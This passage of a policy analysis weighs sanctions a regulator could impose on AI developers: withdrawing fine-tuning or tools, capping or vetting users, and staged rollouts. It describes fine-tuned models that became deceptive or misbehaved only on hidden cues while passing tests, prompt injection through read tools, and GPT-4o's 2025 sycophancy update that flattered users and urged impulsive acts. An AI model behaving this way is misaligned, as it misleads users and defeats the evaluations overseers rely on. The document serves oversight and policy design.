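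The regulator could instead require the provider to screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check that fails the job if the file contains too much violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. A check like this should stop the most obviously harmful files, but insecure code and bad financial advice fall into none of the four categories. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may look completely innocuous.

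Screening can also reject good data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, one customer complained that the company had refused a file that followed its policies and hadn't explained why. Another had spent time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. Two complaints don't show how often screening goes wrong, but a regulator could reasonably require the provider to give reasons and offer an appeal.

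A third option is to test every tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI assesses each one in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content that it looks for in the training data. Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds.

These categories mostly concern offensive or dangerous content. None of OpenAI's 13 covers deception, false answers or flattering the user. Deception rose more than anything else when Schreiber and Goldstein tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and Domingues and colleagues measure the other two. A tuned model might pass all 13 checks and still have become much less honest. A better test would compare the tuned model with the original across a wide range of behaviours. The Frontier Model Forum suggests such comparisons, which can also reveal a suspicious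 gain in ability.

Even a broad test can miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some attempts to remove emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular cue. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the fixes reduced misbehaviour, but that the cues included entirely harmless prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein describe another case, in which a change to the training data cut the rate of misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20 to about 3 percent, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

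Repeated testing can also be unreliable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model trained on the same data with the same settings as before had failed checks that the earlier version had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. A regulator should therefore ask for several runs and specify what records the provider keeps. Microsoft's service stores only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable, so an inspector could not tell whether a model had passed easily or narrowly.

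The choice between these options depends on the original fault. If one customer evaded the rules, approval and closer screening may be enough. If the provider's tests passed a dangerous model, the regulator has little reason to rely on them, so it should stop new fine-tuning until the provider fixes them. Full withdrawal is also easier to verify, because an inspector can submit a job and see whether the service refuses it.

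### What customers lose without fine-tuning

Microsoft advertises fine-tuning as a way to train a model on more examples than fit in a prompt and get better results than prompting alone. Customers can also use shorter prompts, which saves money and speeds up answers. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* recommended the feature for classification, interpreting an industry's data and teaching the model specialised business knowledge. If fine-tuning were withdrawn, a company that had built a product around a tuned model would have to rebuild the product. A customer asked in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money spent on a tuned model would be wasted once OpenAI retired the underlying model.

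Some of these customers could instead put a few examples in every prompt, but this costs more per request and may not avoid the risk entirely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which examples in the prompt alone produced misaligned answers 2 to 17 percent of the time for medical and security topics, though never for insecure code.

Other customers could move to an open-weight model and tune it themselves, which could leave the public worse off. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model. *Beyond Training* notes that the controls a platform runs outside the model can survive, but customers who moved would no longer be subject to them. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting existing low-risk customers, such as a firm that sorts invoices, continue under closer testing.

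Withdrawal does not affect jailbreaks of the original model, its ordinary errors or anything the developer does with it internally. It also does little to stop distillation.

### Grades of tool access

A language model cannot open a web page or send a message by itself. It writes a request in an agreed format that names the action and its details, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then selects the next action. Repeating this process many times turns a model that answers questions into an agent that can pursue a task.

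Tools vary widely in what they let a model do, so an order to withdraw "tool access" may be broader than necessary. The grades below come from reasoning about what each permission allows, not from measured rates of harm.

| What the model may do | Example | Main danger | Narrower restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the web or open a customer's files | Following hostile instructions hidden in a document | Approved sites and files only |
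| Run code | Test a program or analyse data | Faulty or malicious programs | A sealed machine with no network |
| Write to outside systems | Send email or edit a database | Deleted data, fraud, attacks on others | A person approves each action |
| Spend money | Buy goods or rent servers | Financial loss, or resources for further harm | A spending limit |
| Act unattended | Work for hours towards a goal | Mistakes accumulate before anyone notices | Time limits and scheduled reviews |

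Permissions can be more dangerous together than separately. If a model can both read a company's confidential files and send email, a hostile instruction in one document could lead it to send those files to a stranger. With only one of these permissions, it could leak little or nothing. Permission to run unattended makes every other permission riskier, because nobody is there to stop the first mistake from leading to a second.

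Running code is hard to classify, because a program with an internet connection can also send messages, change remote databases and make purchases. An order that banned browsing but let the model run code on a connected machine would achieve very little. Running code on an isolated machine is fairly safe. Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning service, for example, runs the code that customers submit as graders without network access and limits it to one processor core, two gigabytes of memory and two minutes. These limits are meant to contain customers' code, but a provider could apply similar ones to programs that a model writes.

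A regulator would do better to define the permitted actions than to list products by name. If a model had deleted customers' files, for example, the regulator could let it keep reading files but require a person to approve each deletion. This would address the fault with much less disruption than removing every tool. However, approval works only if people pay attention, and someone who has to review hundreds of requests a day may soon stop reading them.

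### Tools that customers build themselves

The developer can switch off the tools it runs on its own servers, such as a search feature in its chatbot, for everyone at once. People who use the app cannot easily replace these tools, but programmers who use the API can, because their own software can carry out actions that the model describes in text.

OpenAI's product changes show how this kind of work can move to the customer. The company scheduled Agent Builder, one of its products for making agents, to shut down on 30 November 2026. It recommended that customers switch to its Agents SDK, a kit for programmers, or to an agent product within ChatGPT. It also planned to retire a feature that stored reusable prompts that day, and told customers to put the prompts in their own code. OpenAI was not responding to a sanction, and it wanted its customers to succeed, but programmers could make much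 the same move if a regulator ordered a developer to stop running tools.

*Beyond Training* argues that such a system's ability depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. This software lets the model use tools repeatedly, remember earlier steps and draw on outside resources. Withdrawing the developer's tools can remove most of that ability for an app user, while a skilled programmer may need only a few days to replace them. This makes withdrawal poorly suited to preventing deliberate misuse, since a capable attacker is more likely to be a programmer than an ordinary app user.

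The developer could also make the API reject requests that use the standard format for calling tools. That would break existing software that relies on this format and probably discourage many customers, but a programmer could have the model describe actions in plain sentences and write software to interpret them. Fine-tuning could make this workaround easier, because customers can train a model to produce structured output more reliably. A regulator that withdraws tool access may therefore want to suspend fine-tuning too.

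Limits on the number of requests are harder for a programmer to get around, because an agent usually needs a new answer from the model after each action. A task that needs 300 requests takes six minutes at 50 requests a minute, the limit on Anthropic's lowest tier, but ten hours at 30 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this effect in a hypothetical scenario where a company restored an old hourly limit. A strict limit would also block a business that sorts thousands of customer messages a day without agents, so the order would need exemptions. And an attacker could split the work across many accounts, as the distillation campaigns against Anthropic did.

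The developer can also look in its logs for signs of a home-made agent, such as a long series of requests containing the results of actions. But it sees only what the customer's software sends back. When the developer runs the tool itself, it can keep the code on a sealed machine and record what happened. If customers respond to a ban by running the same code on their own computers, with a full internet connection, the ban may make their use more dangerous.

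One solution is for the developer to withdraw hosted tools from the app and require API customers to describe and limit any tools they connect. The developer could then suspend customers whose requests don't match their descriptions. It wouldn't be able to detect every violation, but the rule would give honest companies a clear standard and the developer a reason to act when it found a breach.

### What removing tools costs and leaves in place

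The same capabilities make tools both useful and risky. Without search, a model cannot look up news or check a claim against a current source, so some of its answers may become less accurate. If it cannot run code, it can no longer test the programs it writes or run calculations on large tables. If it cannot write to other systems, a person has to copy its work into them by hand. A small business that uses an agent to handle orders may have no staff for this, so the sanction may need to allow it time to change over.

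Losing tool access would probably put more pressure on a developer than losing fine-tuning, because it would affect ordinary users of the developer's newest models. The regulator could also tighten the sanction in stages. It could first require human approval for purchases and changes to outside systems, then suspend the tools that make them if the developer missed a deadline. It could remove tools for reading information and running code in a sealed environment only in a serious case. The regulator could restore permissions in reverse order as the developer showed it had repaired the fault.

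Removing tools helps most against harmful autonomous action, at least among users who cannot rebuild them. It also slows some misuse, because a fraudster has to send each message personally or write software to do it. But the model can still explain how to commit the fraud, and someone seeking help with a pathogen may need only text. Rivals can still copy the model by training on its answers. The developer's own researchers can also keep giving it tools unless the order covers internal use.

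## Capping the number of users and screening who they are

Removing fine-tuning or tools changes what every user can do with a model. A regulator can instead limit how many people use it, how much each person uses it, or who may use it. Four orders of this kind are easy to confuse.

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users. A ceiling of one million would force the developer to cut off nine million people, and someone would have to choose which ones. A stop on new users would let all ten million stay, so the number would fall only as people left. If 3 percent left each month, about 17 percent would be gone after six months. A limit on use per account would let anyone join but restrict how much each account could be used in an hour or a day. Vetted access would admit everyone who passed a check, with no cap on the total.

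| Order | Existing users | New users | What remains unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on total users | Some lose access if the number is already too high | Join when a place is free | Use by each person |
| Stop on new users | Stay | Refused | Use by existing users |
| Limit per account | Stay, with less use | Join on the same terms | Number of accounts |
| Vetted access | Stay if they pass | Join if they pass | Total number, unless the order also sets one |

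O'Brien and colleagues listed caps on the number of end users alongside caps on prompts, as if both served the same purpose. Tech Policy Press (2024), which summarises the toolkit, recommends rate limits against high-volume misuse such as large phishing campaigns. A rate limit slows down a phishing campaign without excluding the person running it. Tech Policy Press recommends blocking or pre-approving users when the developer needs to keep particular people out.

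Any of these orders also has to define a user. A business with a single API account may serve a million people through its own app, and a reseller may hold thousands of accounts. Unless the developer checks identities, it can count only accounts, so even a simple cap on the number of users may require some vetting.

### Ordinary errors grow with use

Harm from ordinary errors is roughly proportional to use. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, it will do so about 100 times in a million conversations and about 50 times in half a million. Halving the number of users roughly halves the harm if the people excluded used the model about as much as those who remain. A cap that mostly excluded occasional users would reduce harm less.

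According to OpenAI figures from October 2025, reported by Gizmodo, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07 percent, about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, but a bad answer could matter a great deal to anyone in such distress. At the 0.15 percent rate, a service with one million weekly users would have 1,500 people showing signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and one with 10,000 would still have 15.

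Repairing the model can reduce this kind of harm more than a cap does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an update raised the share of suicide-related responses that followed OpenAI's rules from 77 to 91 percent in testing, so the share that broke them fell by about 60 percent, from 23 to 9 percent. A cap would have had to exclude about 60 percent of users to achieve the same reduction. It could still help while the developer prepares a repair, if the people it excludes don't switch to a worse chatbot.

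### The chance of at least one offender

Caps work differently against rare but severe misuse, where a single offender may be enough to cause a disaster. Let *m* be the share of users who would attempt such misuse and *N* the number of users. The chance that any one user is not an offender is 1 − *m*. If users are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is an offender is (1 − *m*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one offender is therefore:

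1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The offender shares in these examples are invented.

| Users | Share of offenders | Expected offenders | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

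If one user in 100,000 is an offender, cutting the number of users from ten million to one million reduces the expected number of offenders from 100 to about 10. That is a large benefit if the offence is fraud, because each fraudster does separate damage. If the offence is making a pathogen, the chance that there is at least one offender hardly changes, and the cap has to be very low before it helps much.

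When *m* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *N* multiplied by *m*, the expected number of offenders. Screening that makes offenders a hundred times rarer therefore has the same effect as excluding 99 percent of users. At a 9.5 percent risk, such screening allows a million people to use the model instead of 10,000.

A hundredfold reduction would be hard to achieve, though, because the check would have to refuse 99 out of every 100 offenders while admitting almost every honest applicant. If it also refused half of the honest applicants, offenders would make up a larger share of those admitted, and the reduction would be only fiftyfold. The chance of at least one offender among a million admitted users would then be about 18 percent. Nobody appears to have measured what share of offenders or of honest applicants a real vetting scheme for AI refuses.

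### How common misuse is

The true share of offenders is also unknown. The largest published number comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, which gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Dividing that by the number of users would not give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions as well as for harmful use, and one person can open many accounts.

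Counts for particular offences are much smaller. goargulaainews.web.app (2026) summarises an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for AI-assisted cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. If every report concerned a different person, that would be about one in 6,300 of the 800 million weekly users that Gizmodo's figures imply for the previous autumn. This is only a rough guide, because several reports may concern the same person and the number of users has probably changed since.

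All these counts miss undetected offenders. A regulator setting a cap would need the developer's estimate of how many distinct people or organisations commit the specific offence the regulator is worried about. A rate for child-safety reports would be little use in deciding how many people should have access to a model that can help design a pathogen.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula applies to independent users, but accounts are often linked. In its report on distillation, Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. If offending accounts cluster like this, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same share of bad accounts, but the damage is greater when one does appear.

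The share of offenders also changes when the number of users falls, because someone who badly wants a dangerous capability will try harder to get a place than someone who wants help with a holiday itinerary. Suppose a million users include ten offenders and a cap cuts the total to 10,000. If the developer keeps users at random, probably none of the ten will remain, but several might if it keeps those who apply first or use the model most. A stop on new users has a related weakness, since offenders who have already joined stay.

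Offenders also differ in how dangerous they are. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis, 560 used AI to write malware, while only 54 used it to help move through a network the attacker had already entered. The share of actors Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second six months.

Vetting can make an offender who passes more dangerous, because developers often relax safeguards for vetted users. If screening makes offenders a hundred times rarer but each one can do ten times as much damage, the expected harm falls only tenfold. A regulator that orders vetted access after a safeguard has failed should therefore specify whether vetted users get the ordinary safeguards or weaker ones.

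### What trusted users receive

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were running trusted-access schemes for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with one published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to build a working demonstration of an attack on the flaw and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model builds the demonstration but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised and authorised work, builds the demonstration and runs it against the site.

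OpenAI has since renamed the levels and now offers Daybreak Blue, which suits most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which permits more advanced testing and is generally open only to organisations. Users approved for Red need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model. Even after approval, the relaxed safeguards apply only once an administrator enables them for particular people or projects.

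Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations and has no default limit on users. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, allows up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access, for tests of critical systems such as power grids, allows up to 25. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until its number of users is back within the limit, so a small automatic user cap is already in commercial use.

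Those caps limit the number of users in each organisation but not the total. Two hundred organisations with 75 users each would have 15,000 users. If offenders were as common among them as in the unscreened example (one in 100,000), the chance of there being at least one would be about 14 percent.

Developers that restrict some models to vetted users still offer much to the general public. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone else, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in dangerous areas. A regulator could impose a similar arrangement as a sanction, restricting only the faulty or dangerous ability to vetted users. Ordinary customers would lose little, but the sanction would also put little pressure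 on the developer.

### How the checks work

Screening starts by checking that the applicant is a real person. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo card, and sometimes a live selfie. It rejects photocopies and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

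A passport doesn't show why someone wants the model, so Anthropic also asks for evidence of purpose, and for more of it as the permissions grow. For Red Team Access, a security firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

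Applicants must also protect their accounts. OpenAI requires individuals seeking Daybreak access to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. The key makes an account harder to steal or casually share, because a password alone is no longer enough. Anthropic's two higher tiers require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft link their cloud account to an Anthropic account by running a command that proves they administer the cloud account. Anthropic's approval of a customer can then also apply on the cloud service, which an order addressed only to the developer might otherwise not cover.

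Checks for biology put more weight on the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The applicant must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats, and it must report any suspected unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

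Screening users takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but says high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. These schemes cover only people who want extra permissions. If a regulator suddenly ordered a developer to vet everyone who used a popular model, the queue would be far longer, and the developer would have to cut most users off at first or let them continue unchecked while it worked through the applications.

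*Beyond Training* identifies another difficulty with checking customers at this stage. Proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers began with model training, which involves long computing jobs for a few large, identifiable clients. A finished model receives huge numbers of requests, often from other software. *Beyond Training* considers the same companies capable of doing the checks but finds that nobody has worked out how the checks would operate. Checking the account holder doesn't identify the person who typed a particular request into the account holder's app.

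### Resold accounts and contractors

Both companies try to close this gap by restricting what approved customers may do for others. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its extra permissions for clients. Under the managed-service option, the firm's staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which outside customers can prompt the model directly.

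Rules on who may use a model restrict honest firms more effectively than resellers. Special access routes with easier terms attract people who want to evade the ordinary terms. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security research programmes and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all of them.

The best-documented case of outsiders reaching a partner-only model began on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day and had used the model regularly since. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one member worked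 for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's own. Nothing suggests that the incident caused serious harm, but a group with worse intentions might have got in the same way.

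David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies, but Lindner thought thousands of their employees probably had it. The formula supports his reasoning if the offence is sharing or borrowing access, which is presumably far more common than planning an attack. If each of 40 companies gave access to 100 people, and one person in 1,000 was willing to let a friend in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 98 percent.

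In this case, however, the weak point was Anthropic's own contractor, so stricter checks on the 40 companies would not have helped. An order for vetted access should cover everyone with working credentials, including the developer's suppliers. It should also require logs that show unexpected use of those credentials, because the group had apparently kept its access for two weeks by the time Bloomberg reported it.

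Developers can also make mistakes in their own checks. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. So a regulator can't assume that everyone on an approved list has passed the checks.

### South Korea and DeepSeek

In February 2025, South Korea stopped new users from downloading the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, had begun examining the chatbot in January and found that the company was not open enough about passing data to third parties and might be collecting too much personal information. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from the South Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores on 15 February, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's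 AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

People who already had the app could keep using it. One market researcher estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the country in late January. The suspension did nothing to protect their data, and a commission official advised them to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. The service also remained available on the web, so new users could probably still start there.

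The commission chose a partial measure because it had not finished investigating. It told The Korea Daily that a complete ban could be controversial before it had officially established DeepSeek's liability (*Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*). Fortune (2025) reported that the commission recommended the suspension and DeepSeek accepted, which makes it a negotiated interim measure and not a binding sanction.

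On 24 April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred user data and prompts without permission when it launched in South Korea. Downloads resumed four days later (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025), 72 days after they had stopped. By then, DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and released a Korean-language version. But it had accepted only part of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert dates the end of the case to 27 November 2025, seven months after downloads resumed.

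The suspension may have encouraged DeepSeek to make changes, since it was losing new customers in a market where it had just become popular. The company also faced an investigation and bad publicity, so nobody can say how much the lost downloads contributed. The suspension gave users little protection, because the fault affected every user's data and stopping new users limited only how many more people it would reach. A limit on new users would work better for a problem like a safety team that can't keep up with growth. Bank regulators use limits on new customers in a similar way.

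### Who should keep the list

OpenAI and Anthropic currently write the criteria for trusted access, judge applications and decide when to withdraw access. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. These terms may be reasonable for an optional commercial programme, but they are harder to defend when a regulator has ordered that only approved users may use the model.

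*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should run access tiers. The lowest tier would offer deliberately limited models for learning, which people could use anonymously. A middle tier for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The top tier would restrict the most capable systems to vetted organisations and record how those organisations use them. An independent body would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any one of these indicated.

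The proposal contains something close to an intermediate sanction. If evaluators showed that a system's safeguards could be removed, the system would get the narrowest access its tier permits, or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. The developer could regain wider access by proving that it had fixed the problem.

A public regulator would apply the same rules to competing developers, who would no longer decide which of their own customers to trust. But *MAIAM* is an untested design, and some of its boundaries look too broad. It pushes systems towards the top tier if they work for long periods with authority over outside actions, as many ordinary coding agents do in 2026. Vetting everyone who uses such agents would require a very large staff and give the regulator a sensitive record of who uses AI and why.

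It seems more practical for the regulator to publish the criteria, audit a sample of decisions and hear appeals, while the developer or a specialist company checks the documents. Anthropic and the US government already divide the work in joint reviews of a small number of sensitive cases, although Anthropic retains control of the programme.

People left off an access list may object that it is unfair, whoever runs it. Anthropic's first 50 or so Mythos partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June 2026 but declined to name them. A hospital or small software company outside the group had to defend itself without the model and couldn't see which organisations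 had been chosen.

The objection is stronger when the list results from a sanction. The developer caused the fault, but much of the harm would fall on its unlisted customers, who would lose a useful tool that their listed competitors kept. Established firms can also produce accreditations and references more easily. Sorting people by nationality would be crude as well as unfair, and Anthropic could not do it when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of its models in June 2026.

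Vetting is meant to favour some applicants over others, since a power company's security team has a better claim to an attack tool than a stranger does. The regulator can still limit favouritism by publishing the criteria, admitting everyone who meets them, setting deadlines for decisions and giving reasons for refusals. If it also caps the number of users and too many applicants qualify, it could fill the remaining places by lottery. A lottery would give a new firm the same chance as an old customer and make it harder for an offender to secure a place by applying first.

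## Ordering a rollout in stages

User caps and access lists determine who may use a model today, but not how the restriction ends. An order for a staged rollout specifies both. Each larger group gets the model, or a repaired version of it, only when the results so far meet conditions written into the order. If the model is already public, the order has to start by cutting off most users, which makes it far more disruptive than an order issued before release.

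Staging a rollout can let the developer learn about faults while few people use the model. It can also give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. A first group of users that suits one of these purposes may be nearly useless for the other.

### What the order has to settle

| Part | What it fixes | Example: a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|
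| Groups | Who gets access at each stage | 1,000 volunteers, then 100,000 people drawn at random, then everyone |
| Length | A minimum time, a minimum amount of use, or both | 30 days and 30,000 medical conversations |
| Measurement | What the developer counts, and who checks the count | Dangerous answers, with doctors reviewing every suspected case |
| Moving on | The result that opens the next stage | No confirmed dangerous answer |
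| Moving back | The result that closes a stage | Two confirmed dangerous answers, or one injury |
| Decision | Who judges the result, and by when | The regulator, within ten days |

In this example, a single confirmed dangerous answer would hold the rollout where it was while the developer looked for the cause.

Stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If an order set only a minimum time, a developer could pass a stage in which hardly anyone used the model. If it set only a minimum amount of use, the stage could end within a weekend, before slow harms such as emotional dependence appeared.

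The developer shouldn't be the only judge of the results. It loses sales until the next stage opens, so it has a reason to repair the original fault but also a reason not to look hard for new ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should choose who gets early access. The board could pick testers with a wider range of uses, and the testers wouldn't fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. The proposal concerned voluntary releases, but the argument seems stronger for a sanction, because the developer has already failed once.

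A rollout can return to an earlier stage only while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, which ended the staged release. An order therefore has to cover the security of the weights as well as the list of users.

### How many sessions reveal a fault

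Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of sessions, and one session doesn't affect another. The chance that *n* sessions pass without the fault is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, by the same reasoning that gave the chance of having no offenders among a given number of users. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, *n* is about 30,000 sessions.

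By the same rule, if 30,000 sessions show no fault, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below one in 10,000. At ten million sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 1,000 faults daily.

Real stages need more use than the rule suggests. The rule holds only if somebody recognises and reports every fault, and if any session could reveal the fault. If people report only one fault in ten, the 30,000 sessions become 300,000. If the fault affects only one person in 10,000, such as someone with a rare illness, a group of 1,000 has a 9.5 percent chance of including anyone affected, however many sessions it runs.

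It is even harder to confirm that a fault has become more common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the company had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI estimated that the share of replies with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. By a standard calculation, a live test would need about 235,000 conversations with each model to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a rise that small.

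A simulation like this exposes nobody to the new model, so a regulator could sensibly require one before the first live stage. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, it would take about 35,000 live replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation. But the simulation replays what people asked an older model, so it can't show what they will attempt once they discover what the new one can do.

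### Three stages, with and without a reporting delay

In this example, which uses invented inputs, a developer releases a model to 1,000 people, then to 100,000, then to 10 million. Each person has one session a day, the fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and the developer stops the rollout as soon as it hears of one case. The table shows the chance that 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million people will have access when the rollout stops.

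| Length of each early stage | Reporting delay | 1,000 people | 100,000 people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 50% | 50% | Almost 0 |
| 7 days | 10 days | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 30 days | None | 95% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 86% | 14% | Almost 0 |

With week-long stages and no reporting delay, the first group runs 7,000 sessions and has an even chance of encountering the fault. If it doesn't, the second group almost certainly will on its first day, when it runs 100,000 sessions. With a ten-day delay on the same timetable, the second group always gets access before the first report can arrive, and the public does too in two cases out of three. By the time the public gets access, the second group has had about 70 faulty sessions, and the public then has about 1,000 more each day.

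With month-long stages, the same delay does much less harm, because most reports still arrive while only 1,000 people have the model. The developer could also reduce the harm by waiting after each stage, for as long as reports usually take to arrive, before giving more people access. Without any stages, all ten million people would have the faulty model from the first day, and a ten-day delay would result in roughly 10,000 faulty sessions.

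### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A rollout stage can include many sessions and still miss a fault that nobody is measuring. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

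The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response.

The flattery was common enough to appear in fewer than 30,000 sessions, and the small trial probably contained many examples of it. But the trial measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often enjoy flattery, so the fault improved the results. OpenAI had also used those ratings as a training signal for the update, and it believes they may have helped cause the problem. With more users, OpenAI would have collected more thumbs-up ratings but learned no more about the fault.

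OpenAI spotted the problem by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could recover quickly because it had an older version ready to run, so an order should require the developer to keep one. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a launch, and sometimes add an early trial for volunteers. A regulator could go further and let a panel of testers halt a stage on its own judgment, even when the measurements look good.

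### Vetted partners as a test group

Regulators and developers tend to start with vetted organisations because they seem safe. But few of these organisations will try to make a pathogen or rob a bank, so a first stage without incidents provides very little evidence about misuse. Hired attackers can partly make up for this, though they may not think of what a determined criminal would try.

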